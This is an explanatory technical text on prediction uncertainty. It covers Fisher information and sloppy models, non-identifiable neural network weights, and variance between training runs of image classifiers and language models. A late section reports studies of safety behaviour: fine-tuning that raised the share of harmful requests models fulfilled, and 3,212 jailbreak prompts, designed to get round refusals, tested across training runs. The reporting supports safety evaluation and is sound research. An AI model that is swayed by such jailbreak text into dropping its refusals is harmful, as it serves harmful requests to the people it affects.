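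When the errors are small enough for the model to behave almost linearly, the inverse matrix $F^{-1}$ contains the variances and covariances of the fitted parameters. Let $y$ be something the analyst wants to predict, and let its gradient $g$ be the list of its derivatives with respect to the parameters. Small errors in the parameters change $y$ by a weighted sum of those errors, with the entries of $g$ as the weights. The earlier formula for the variance of a weighted sum then gives

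$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx g^T F^{-1} g .$$

A matrix like $F$ has a set of perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_p$, its eigenvectors, each with a number $\lambda_k$, its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector is a combination of parameters. The errors in different combinations are uncorrelated, and the error in combination $v_k$ has variance $1/\lambda_k$. Stiff combinations have large eigenvalues and sloppy ones have small eigenvalues. In these terms the variance of the prediction is

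$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \sum_k \frac{(g \cdot v_k)^2}{\lambda_k} .$$

Each term is the squared sensitivity of the prediction to one combination of parameters, multiplied by the variance of that combination. A very small eigenvalue makes its term large unless $g \cdot v_k$ is also very small. A prediction is therefore well determined when its gradient has almost no component along the sloppy combinations, as with the sum of the two unknowns in the earlier example.

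### Two decaying substances

Suppose a container holds one unit each of two substances that decay at unknown rates $a$ and $b$, and an instrument measures only the total that remains:

$$y(t) = e^{-at} + e^{-bt} .$$

The true rates are $a = 1$ and $b = 1.2$. An analyst measures the total at times 0.5, 1 and 2, each time with an error of 0.01. The Fisher information matrix is

$$F \approx \begin{pmatrix} 3006 & 2431 \\ 2431 & 1989 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

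and its eigenvalues are about 4981 and 13.7. Raising $a$ by 0.1 gives $\delta^T F \delta = 30$, a change that the measurements would reveal. Raising $a$ by 0.1 and lowering $b$ by 0.123 gives only 0.34, because one substance then decays faster and the other slower, and the total barely changes.

Inverting the matrix gives standard deviations of 0.17 for $a$ and 0.21 for $b$, with a correlation of −0.994. The table shows how well the analyst can predict several quantities, and what the standard deviations would be if they ignored the correlation.

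| Quantity | True value | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ignoring the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at time 1.5 | 0.388 | 0.008 | 0.077 |
| First substance alone at time 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Difference $a - b$ | −0.2 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The total at time 1.5 is accurate to about 2%, although each rate is uncertain by about 17%. The total's gradient with respect to the rates is (−0.335, −0.248), with length 0.417, but its component along the sloppy combination is only 0.019. A prediction whose gradient had the same length but pointed entirely along the sloppy combination would have a standard deviation of 0.11.

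Very different rates give almost the same totals. If both rates were 1.095, each of the three measured totals would change by at most 0.0023, and the total at time 1.5 would be 0.387. With rates of 0.9 and 1.33, each measured total would be within 0.01 of its original value, and the total at time 1.5 would be 0.395. The data therefore do not show whether the rates differ.

Predictions outside the measured range are less reliable. At time 4, the standard deviation of the total is only 0.006, but the total has fallen to 0.027, so the relative error is 21%.

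More measurements of the total would eventually determine the two rates, but slowly. A single measurement of the first substance alone, at time 1 with the same error of 0.01, would cut the standard deviation of $a-b$ from 0.38 to 0.064. Reaching 0.064 by measuring only the total would take about 36 rounds of the original three measurements.

The formula is an approximation that can be poor along the sloppy combinations. For example, it puts $a = 0.8$ only 1.2 standard deviations from the true value. But if the three measurements were exactly right, no value of $b$ would fit them well with $a = 0.8$. The best value would miss the last measurement by about 0.025, two and a half times its error.

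Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) warn in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* that the Fisher matrix formula can misestimate the uncertainty of predictions. Along a sloppy combination, the quadratic effect that the matrix measures is small, so higher-order effects, which the formula leaves out, provide most of the constraint on the parameters. In a model of cell signalling, the formula greatly overestimated the uncertainty of one prediction. It can also underestimate uncertainty, which may lead a scientist to reject a correct model. They recommend a slower Monte Carlo method, which draws many sets of parameters in proportion to how well they fit the data and calculates the prediction for each set.

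### Fitting parameters together or measuring them singly

Sloppiness is common in models with many parameters. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism, daily rhythms and signalling inside cells. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the data would leave the sloppiest combination of parameters more than a thousand times as uncertain as the stiffest. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between important and unimportant combinations. Most combinations also involved many parameters, so a modeller could not remove the unimportant combinations simply by deleting individual parameters.

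Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how uncertain the parameters would be if a scientist fitted each model to ideal data, with 100 data points per parameter and 10% error in each point. In most of the models, many parameters would still have 95% intervals in which the highest value was more than twice the lowest.

They then used a signalling model with 48 parameters to compare two ways of getting a prediction. An earlier team had fitted all the parameters together to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The 95% interval of every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the fitted model gave a narrow range for the activity of one protein after a drug blocked part of the signalling network. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions.

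The alternative is to measure each of the 24 parameters this prediction depends on separately. A scientist would have to measure every one to within about 25% to get a similarly useful range. If 23 were measured that precisely and one was uncertain by a factor of 1,000, the prediction would be nearly worthless for about 18 of the 24 possible choices of that one parameter, even though every parameter would still be better known than after the joint fit. The joint fit does better because its parameter errors are correlated in a way that leaves the measured behaviour almost unchanged. Separate measurements have independent errors, some of which fall along the stiff combinations.

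The single measurements were hypothetical, and the comparison covers predictions that resemble the fitted experiments. Sloppiness also depends on the data. Experiments that measure each parameter separately would remove it, as measuring the first substance alone largely did in the decay example.

### Does sloppiness explain why models succeed?

Some researchers have proposed that sloppiness explains why science succeeds. Living cells depend on thousands of quantities that nobody has measured, yet fairly simple models of cells often predict well. These researchers suggest that the behaviour of such systems depends mainly on a few stiff combinations of parameters, so a scientist who gets these right can be wrong about the rest and still predict well.

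Freeborn (2023) argues in *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science* that sloppiness only partly explains why simple models can succeed, because it leaves open why so many systems are sloppy. Part of the answer is that models whose predictions vary smoothly enough with their inputs must be sloppy, but nobody knows how many real systems meet the mathematical conditions.

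His other objection, which bears directly on error bars, is that a prediction can be little affected by errors in the sloppy parameters and still be wrong because the model has the wrong form. Suppose the container in the decay example also holds 0.01 units of a third substance that hardly decays. This amount is no larger than the measurement error, so the two-substance model still fits the three measurements well. At time 10, that model predicts a total of about 0.0001, with a standard deviation of about the same size. The true total is 0.01, roughly a hundred times the prediction.

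Freeborn also points out that the eigenvalues depend on the modeller's choice of parameters. A polynomial built from powers such as $x^5$ and $x^6$ is sloppy between 0 and 1, because these powers have similar shapes and can easily substitute for one another. Rewriting it as a sum of suitable independent shapes can remove the sloppiness completely. The quantity $g^T F^{-1} g$ stays the same, because the gradient changes with the matrix. The variance of a prediction is therefore a better guide to its reliability than the range of the eigenvalues.

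A system's performance can also be insensitive to its parameters. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) calculated how much visual information 1,141 light receptors would gather in different arrangements. A regular grid did better than every random arrangement, but only slightly. In their other examples, including a deep neural network that classifies images, performance near the optimum also depended weakly on many combinations of parameters. Individual parts can still matter. They note that in the fruit fly embryo, knocking out a gene in a sloppy network reduces performance even after all the other parameters readjust.

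### Changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged

Some changes to the weights of a neural network have no effect on any output. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $M$ units, or neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} u_m \max(0,\, w_m \cdot x) .$$

Neuron $m$ multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights $w_m$, adds up the products, replaces a negative total with zero, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight $u_m$.

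Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. This is called a permutation symmetry. The decay example has one too, because exchanging the two rates gives the same curve. A layer of five neurons has 120 equivalent orderings, and a layer of 40 has about $8 \times 10^{47}$. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the output unchanged, which is called a scaling symmetry.

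No amount of data can determine which of the equivalent sets of weights is the true one. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, separates this uncertainty from uncertainty that affects the outputs. He considers a Bayesian neural network, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights instead of choosing one set. Its uncertainty about a new observation $y$ at input $x$ splits into two parts:

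$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, w)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(f_w(x)\big) ,$$

where $w$ now stands for all the weights. The first part is the noise in the observation itself. The second is the disagreement between possible sets of weights about the output. If the data determine the function, the second part goes to zero even though the weights remain uncertain.

A network with more neurons than it needs can also divide one neuron's output between two neurons without changing the network's overall output. For example, a neuron with a single input, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2 has the output $4\max(0,x)$. Two neurons produce the same total if one has both weights equal to 1 and the other has both equal to $\sqrt{3}$, because their outputs are $\max(0,x)$ and $3\max(0,x)$. The output can be divided in other proportions too, so the equivalent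 weights form a continuous line rather than isolated points.

Developers often add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights during training, which removes the scaling freedom. For example, incoming and outgoing weights of 4 and 1 give the same function as 2 and 2, but their squares sum to 17 instead of 8. The penalty doesn't remove the freedom to split a neuron, because the neuron with weights of 2 and 2 can be split into two neurons whose squared weights also sum to 8.

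Rügamer tested the theory on data from a known network with five hidden neurons and five inputs. He fitted networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 hidden neurons to between 64 and 16,384 examples. With five hidden neurons, the predictions converged on the true function as the data grew, but the overall variance of the weights stayed constant. This variance disappeared within a single ordering of the neurons. In the wider networks, the computation was split among the neurons in the proportions the theory predicted. The proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer that can represent the true function exactly.

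A continuous symmetry of the weights gives the Fisher matrix an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so the matrix has no inverse. Predictions can still be well determined, because moving the weights along the symmetry does not change the network's function. The derivative of every output in that direction is therefore zero on every possible input, and so is the derivative of any average of outputs. This kind of non-identifiability does not affect any summary quantity of the network's behaviour and matters only for interpreting individual weights.

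### Sloppiness that comes from the input data

Other directions leave the outputs almost unchanged only on inputs like those in the training data. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results. The derivative of its output with respect to a weight is the corresponding feature. With $n$ training examples, the Fisher matrix is therefore $n/\sigma^2$ times the input correlation matrix, which contains the average product of every pair of features. If the inputs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, the model is sloppy.

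In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) argue that deep networks are also sloppy because of their data. They measured the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix for photographs, text and bird sounds. In each case the eigenvalues covered a very wide range and were spread nearly evenly on a logarithmic scale, much like the Fisher eigenvalues of sloppy models. Earlier work had found that the two sets of eigenvalues are closely related in deep networks.

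In a linear model, unequal eigenvalues do not make predictions worse on average if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Let $\lambda_k$ now be an eigenvalue of the input correlation matrix. The Fisher eigenvalue is $n\lambda_k/\sigma^2$, and the average of $(g \cdot v_k)^2$ over new inputs is $\lambda_k$. The average contribution to the variance of a prediction is then

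$$\frac{\lambda_k}{n\lambda_k/\sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

for every direction, stiff or sloppy. A model with 100 weights and many more training examples has an average prediction variance of about $100\,\sigma^2/n$, however unequal the eigenvalues are.

The result changes if the new inputs come from a different distribution. Suppose $\lambda_k$ is 0.0001 in the training data, but the new inputs have an average squared component of 0.01 in the same direction. That direction's contribution rises from $\sigma^2/n$ to $100\,\sigma^2/n$, as much as all 100 directions combined contributed before.

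Mao and colleagues mainly study how predictions change during training. In earlier experiments, researchers had trained networks with between 0.6 million and 50 million weights to sort small photographs into ten categories, using different designs and training methods. At each stage of training, they recorded each network's probabilities for the possible answers. They then made a map that placed networks with similar predictions close together. A two-dimensional map reproduced 71% of the structure in the distances between networks, and 50 dimensions reproduced 98%, although the full space of possible predictions in such problems can have a million dimensions or more.

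The mathematical analysis covers linear models and some closely related models. At every training step, the error along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $1 - \alpha\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. With a step size of 0.5, 100 steps reduce the error to 0.6% of its initial value if the eigenvalue is 0.1, but leave 99.95% of it if the eigenvalue is 0.00001. Training therefore changes the predictions mainly along a few directions. The number of these directions depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall, how large the initial weights are compared with the true weights, and how long training lasts.

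Mao and colleagues caution that deep networks are not sloppy in the classical sense. The set of all predictions a model can produce, called the model manifold, is narrow in a classical sloppy model, with a few long dimensions and many short ones, like a ribbon. A large enough deep network can fit even randomly assigned labels, so its model manifold extends widely in every direction. The part that networks pass through in training is still narrow, unless the initial weights are very far from the usual values. The agreement between trained networks is therefore evidence about a particular combination of data and training, and does not show that a network with different weights would behave similarly.

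### Weights that fit the same data but predict differently

Non-identifiability is harmful when the data leave a combination of weights undetermined and predictions on new inputs depend on that combination. Suppose a linear model has two input features that are always equal in the training data, and the correct output is their shared value. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit perfectly, and all such pairs give the same predictions on new inputs in which the features are equal. But for an input of 1 and 0, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give an output of 0.5, while weights of 3 and −2 give 3. A penalty on squared weights would select 0.5 and 0.5, but the data don't support that choice over the others.

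Neural networks can have this problem in a less obvious form. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, studied Bayesian networks with one hidden layer. A Bayesian network's predictions usually can't be calculated exactly, so they restricted the hidden layer's incoming weights to a finite list of possible values. For each item on the list, ordinary linear regression gives the best outgoing weights. The network's prediction for a new input is then a mixture of bell curves, one for each item, with more weight on the items that fit the training data better.

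In the first experiments, the list contained 200,000 random sets of incoming weights. For some sizes of network and training set, the prediction for a single input had several separate peaks. With ten input features, up to 98% of the sets contributed noticeably to the prediction. With more features, and about as many hidden neurons as training examples, often only one set contributed noticeably and the prediction had a single peak.

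That single peak may have resulted from which weights happened to be on the list, because 200,000 random draws cover very little of the space of possible weights. Fisher and Marzouk therefore constructed 1,000 sets of incoming weights designed to fit the training data equally well. The sets differed by more than the order or scaling of their neurons. Many of them gave different predictions on new inputs, and the mixture could have several peaks even where the mixture from the random list had only one.

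The formula $g^T F^{-1} g$ describes only small changes around one fitted set of weights, so it can badly understate the uncertainty when the distribution has several peaks. Suppose half of the probability lies close to an output of −1 and half close to +1, and each peak has a standard deviation of 0.1. Applied at one peak, the formula would give an error bar of 0.1, although there is an even chance that the correct output is about 2 away. The mean of the whole distribution is zero, which neither group of weights predicts.

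It is unclear how common this is in practice. The experiments used small networks and a restricted set of weights. If all weights were allowed, other solutions might fill the gaps between the peaks, though Fisher and Marzouk note that an error bar based on one solution would still be too small. The inputs were random numbers with equal variance in every direction, unlike the photographs, text and sounds that Mao and colleagues measured. Real data may constrain the important predictions much better.

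In the experiments with constructed weights, prediction uncertainty did not shrink as the training set and the network grew in proportion, and in some cases it increased. This is consistent with Rügamer's finding that output uncertainty disappears with enough data, because he kept the network's size fixed while adding data. His widest network had 240 weights for up to 16,384 examples. Fisher and Marzouk's networks always had more weights than training examples, so their freedom to fit the data grew as data was added. Even when different sets of weights disagree about single inputs, an average over many inputs may be less uncertain, because one set may be right where another is wrong.

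## Networks trained twice: different answers, similar accuracy

Two versions of a network can disagree about many individual inputs and still have nearly the same average accuracy. This happens when their errors on different inputs vary independently. Predictions for one input at a time cannot show whether the errors are independent.

### Joint and marginal predictions

An observer has two coins and knows that the first is fair. The second always lands the same way, but the observer doesn't know which way and considers heads and tails equally likely. A marginal prediction gives the probabilities for a single outcome, and for one toss it is 50% heads for either coin. A joint prediction gives probabilities for several outcomes together, and it differs between the two coins. For two tosses of the fair coin, it is 25% two heads, 25% two tails and 50% one of each. For two tosses of the second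 coin, the observer predicts two heads with probability 50%, two tails with probability 50%, and never one of each.

The difference changes how uncertain a total is. If each head counts as 1 and each tail as 0, every toss has a variance of 1/4. For 100 tosses of the fair coin, the covariances are zero, so the total has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5 heads. For the fixed coin, each of the 9,900 covariances is also 1/4, so the total has a variance of 2,500. Its standard deviation is 50 heads, because the count will be either 0 or 100.

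The uncertainty of a total depends on the covariances between outcomes as well as their variances, so estimating it requires a joint prediction. An ordinary neural network gives only marginal predictions, which supply the variances but not the covariances. Multiplying these predictions together treats the outcomes as independent.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, compared seven prediction methods on artificial problems in which a randomly generated network assigned one of two labels to each point on a plane. They measured each method's loss, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the observed labels' true probability to the probability the method gave them. A perfect method has a loss of zero. The table shows four of the methods.

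| Method | Accuracy | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble of networks with different random starts | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Monte Carlo sampling of weights | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The single network's joint loss on ten labels was roughly ten times its marginal loss on one, as expected from a method that treats labels as independent. The plain ensemble did barely better. Adding a different fixed random function to each member makes the members disagree where they have few training examples. This cut the joint loss by a quarter and left the marginal loss unchanged.

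The methods then had to choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. Methods with a lower joint loss gave up less reward over 50,000 rounds, while marginal loss had no significant correlation with the outcome. (Monte Carlo sampling took too much computation to include.)

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, introduced a way of making joint predictions that takes less computation. A small extra network, the epinet, receives a random number along with the input and shifts the main network's output. Using the same random number for several inputs shifts their outputs together, so averaging over many random numbers gives correlated predictions. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, adding an epinet hardly changed the marginal predictions but made the joint predictions better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks.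 The main network and epinet together had fewer weights than two of the ensemble's networks. The test did not draw its groups of photographs uniformly at random, because such groups might have to be very large to reveal a difference between methods.

### 60,000 training runs

An analyst can observe a joint distribution of errors directly by training the same network many times and recording which inputs each copy gets wrong. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, did this with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories with 10,000 test images. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times each for 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. Only the random seed changed between runs, and it also controlled the random flips, shifts and cut-outs applied to the training images.

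After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%. The standard deviation between runs was 0.149 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. To test whether a developer could get a better network by training many copies and keeping the best one, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. If some seeds produce better networks, the runs that do well on one half should also do well on the other.

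After 4 epochs, runs that did well on the first half of the test images also tended to do well on the second. After 64 epochs, this correlation had almost disappeared. The top quarter of runs on the first half averaged only 0.02 points above the mean on the second half, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second, because these runs had been lucky with particular images.

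### The independent-errors formula

For a fixed set of $n$ test images, let $e_i$ be 1 if a run gets image $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Across runs, $e_i$ has a mean of $\varepsilon_i$, the share of runs that get the image wrong, and a variance of $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. The error rate on the test set is the average of the $e_i$, so the general formula for the variance of a sum gives

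$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)\Big] .$$

Jordan's hypothesis of independent errors sets every covariance to zero. A run that gets one image wrong is then no more likely than other runs to get another image wrong. Only the first sum remains in the formula, which predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points after 64 epochs, close to the observed 0.149.

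Results for individual pairs of images are also consistent with independent errors. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would classify both correctly, and 21.83% did. Among nearly 50 million pairs in the test set, only five differed from the rate expected under independence by 2 percentage points or more.

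The usual standard error, 0.23 points here, estimates how much one network's accuracy would vary across new samples of images. Jordan's figure instead describes the variation across newly trained networks tested on the same images. Retraining causes less variation because almost every run gets the easy images right and the hardest ones wrong, so these images add little to the differences between runs.

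### Estimating the true variance between runs

Let $V$ be the variance, between runs, of accuracy on the whole input distribution. A run's deviation from the mean accuracy is the average of its deviations on all inputs. Squaring that average gives the average product over all pairs of inputs, so $V$ equals the average covariance between errors on two independently drawn inputs. A random test set contains $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of different images, whose covariances average $V$. The expected variance on the test set is therefore

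$$\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error})\big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)V + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{E}\big[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big] .$$

Solving for $V$ gives Jordan's unbiased estimator:

$$\hat V = \frac{n}{n-1}\Big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\Big] .$$

Jordan estimates the variance in true accuracy between runs by subtracting the variance that independent errors would produce from the observed variance, then rescaling the remainder slightly. After 64 epochs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy is only 0.033 points, so the variance is about 20 times smaller than on the test set. After 4 epochs, independent errors would give a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but Jordan observed 0.56. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy is 0.52 points, so those runs did differ in quality.

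Very small correlations matter when there are many tests, as in the formula for equally correlated tests. After 4 epochs, the average covariance between errors on two images was about 0.0006 times the average variance. With 10,000 images, that made the variance of the score more than six times what independent errors would give. After 64 epochs, the average covariance was only about 0.000005 times the average variance.

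With five runs, the sample variance has a relative standard error of about 70%, which would hide an excess of 5% like the one after 64 epochs. Detecting an excess that small takes thousands of runs.

### Calibration and disagreement

Jordan attributes the remaining variation on the test set to calibration. Repeated training runs are calibrated if the share of runs that choose a label matches the chance that the label is right. For instance, among images that 30% of runs label as cats, about 30% should be cats. Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 that image classifiers are approximately calibrated in this way.

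With only two labels, calibration fixes the variance. Let $q$ be the share of runs that label an image positive. The variance of the outcome across runs is $q(1-q)$, whichever label is right. Under calibration, the image is positive with probability $q$, and then a share $1-q$ of the runs are wrong. It is negative with probability $1-q$, and then a share $q$ are wrong. The expected error rate is therefore $2q(1-q)$, twice the variance. If $V$ is negligible, averaging over images gives

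$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) \approx \frac{\text{error rate}}{2n} .$$

A classifier with a 10% error rate on 10,000 test images should therefore vary by about 0.22 points between runs, and a developer can calculate this without retraining it. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-way tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups in every possible way. The predictions matched the observed variation almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. With $k$ labels, calibration implies only that the variance is at least the error rate divided by $nk$.

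Calibration also links accuracy to agreement. Two independently trained networks give an image different labels with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is also the expected error rate. Jiang and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of labels. An evaluator could therefore estimate the error rate on unlabelled inputs by training two networks and counting how often they disagree. In Jordan's experiments, pairs of networks trained for 128 epochs disagreed on 5.19% of the test images, and the average error rate after 64 epochs was 5.58%.

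This method depends on the calibration assumption, which implies that a label is right whenever all runs agree on it. If every run makes the same mistake, two networks will agree on it and the estimated error rate will be too low. As described earlier, language models share errors on Fermi questions, which suggests that this could be a serious problem outside image classification.

No single source of randomness causes the disagreement. Jordan took pairs of runs with identical seeds and multiplied one initial weight by 1.001 in one run of each pair. After 128 epochs, the paired runs disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, almost as many as runs with different seeds. Small differences evidently grow during training until the two networks compute different functions. The networks cannot differ only in the order of their neurons, because reordering neurons would leave every answer unchanged.

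### Short training, unstable fine-tuning and unfamiliar inputs

Lucky seeds can produce better networks in some settings. The table shows Jordan's estimates for five of these settings. The last column gives how much of the variance in test scores reflects true differences in accuracy between runs.

| Setting | Runs | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated true standard deviation (points) | True share of variance |
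|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 60,000 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

BERT is an early language model that comes in two sizes, BERT-base and the larger BERT-large. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised dataset, here one for judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. Fine-tuning BERT-large is unstable, and its test accuracy can vary by more than 15 points between runs, so it helps to train several copies and keep the best. With BERT-base, the runs in the top 15% on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data.

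A large true variance can also be hard to see in the raw scores. On CIFAR-10, doubling the learning rate (the size of the training steps) from its best value raised the estimated true variance fivefold, but the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points.

The other exception is data unlike the training data. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet classifiers on several other test sets. On one designed to resemble the original, the estimated true standard deviation was 0.071 points. On three with deliberately different images, it was between 0.179 and 0.257 points, with the highest value for sketches. At 0.257 points, a group of 50 runs will typically include two that differ by more than a point. Runs that did well on sketches also tended to do slightly better on another set with many sketch-like images, but not on ObjectNet, the third unfamiliar set. Jordan does not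 know why unfamiliar images have this effect.

### Capability scores of large language models

Jordan's 2023 results cover image classifiers and small language models. More recent evidence suggests they carry over only partly to large language models. Average scores on broad capability tests often vary little between training runs. Fine-tuned models can differ much more, as can the rate at which models refuse harmful requests.

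This evidence comes from far fewer runs, because pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) is expensive. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that pretrained a model with 7 billion weights ten times, using about 15,000 hours of GPU time per run. Many researchers do not vary the seed at all. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a survey of 85 papers on language processing, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

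In *PolyPythias* (2025), Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three versions of a model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6% over ten tasks, but their scores on individual tasks differed by up to 1.7 points. The versions shared the first 90% of their training, so fully separate runs might vary more.

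*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for networks with 3 billion weights, trained by two methods with three seeds each. For every category of downstream task, the new method's effect had the same direction in all three seeds. On a grammar benchmark, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across seeds, and the standard method's score varied by 1.6 points. A single pair of runs could therefore have shown the new method either raising or lowering the grammar score.

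Fine-tuning can be much less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They estimate that variation between training runs is about twice the sampling error of their 1,000-question test. With that much variation, they would need about 11 runs of each recipe to reliably detect their largest measured effect, 6.3 points.

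The low score came largely from logic questions, on which that run scored 35.6% while the others scored 56.2% and 54.0%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also describe a change of seed that cut the share of true statements a model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. The model answered "unknown" instead, while its results on the other kinds of statement stayed the same. Such a change causes errors on many questions at once, so the errors are far from independent. Three runs are too few to show how often this happens, but two similar scores and one much lower one resemble the instability of BERT-large.

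Randomness in a model's answers can look like variation between training runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each without retraining them, and found that scores on mathematics tests of 30 and 40 problems varied by 5 to 15 points. Simply comparing scores from different seeds does not remove this noise, but Jordan's estimator would, because the randomness in a model's answer to one question is independent of the randomness in its answer to another.

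### Safety behaviour of large language models

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two language models on two harmless datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They gave each model 440 harmful requests and measured the share it fulfilled. Fine-tuning substantially raised this share in every case. The size of the increase depended on the seed, and in the most extreme case the share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another.

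Chance variation on individual requests could explain much of that gap. Independent errors on 440 requests can produce a standard deviation of up to 2 points. The experiment had 40 groups of five runs, one for each combination of model, dataset, training length and temperature, and the widest group could span about nine points by chance. The published range therefore does not show that some seeds produced models that were more harmful overall.

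Chang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They started with 75 pretrained models of 1 billion weights each, three for each of 25 pretraining data recipes. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training with different seeds, which made 150 models. Each of these models then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. These prompts wrap a harmful request in text designed to get around a model's refusals.

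The researchers calculated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, and correlated these rates across prompts for every pair of models. The average correlation, corrected for sampling noise, was 0.984 for models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed of their safety training. It was 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models trained on different data. The particular pretraining run therefore affects which prompts get past a model's safeguards much more than the choice among these datasets does. As with Jordan's classifiers, repeating a run with the same seed did not reproduce its behaviour. Two reruns, on different hardware, had an average correlation of 0.844 with the original and with each other.

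The average rate of non-refusal also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.44 points among models from the same data recipe, about as large as the differences between recipes. Independent errors on 3,212 prompts could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points, because the variance of a rate between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. More than 90% of the variance must therefore come from differences that affect many prompts together. Some of these differences may be specific to this set of prompts, many of which reuse the same templates, so the variation over a wider population of jailbreaks could be smaller.

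One reason for the contrast with ordinary accuracy may be that jailbreak prompts are designed to be unusual, and Jordan found larger differences between runs on unfamiliar images. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their automatic judge also missed many refusals, giving an average non-refusal rate of 53%, compared with 28% in a check against human labels. Human labels for four of the models still showed closer agreement between models that shared a pretraining run.

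In this experiment, a developer who compared two data recipes using one model from each would have ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduces the standard error from 3.44 to 1.99 points. Averaging also helped in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which measured human-like reasoning biases in models fine-tuned with three seeds. Some biases were almost absent with one seed and strong with another, but the averages over seeds correlated strongly with the biases of the original fine-tuned models.

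## The spread of success rates across questions

An evaluator can estimate the whole distribution of success rates from several attempts at each of many questions, even if no single question's rate is measured precisely.

### Two benchmarks with the same mean accuracy

The earlier example of two models with 50% accuracy can also be recast as one model tested on two benchmarks. The model's success rate is 0.5 on every question in benchmark A. In benchmark B, it is 1 on half of the questions and 0 on the other half. If an evaluator asks each question once, the model gets about half of them right on either benchmark, and adding more questions won't reveal the difference. The evaluator can find it quickly by asking each question twice.

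| Result of two attempts | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 25% | 50% |
| One right | 50% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 25% | 50% |

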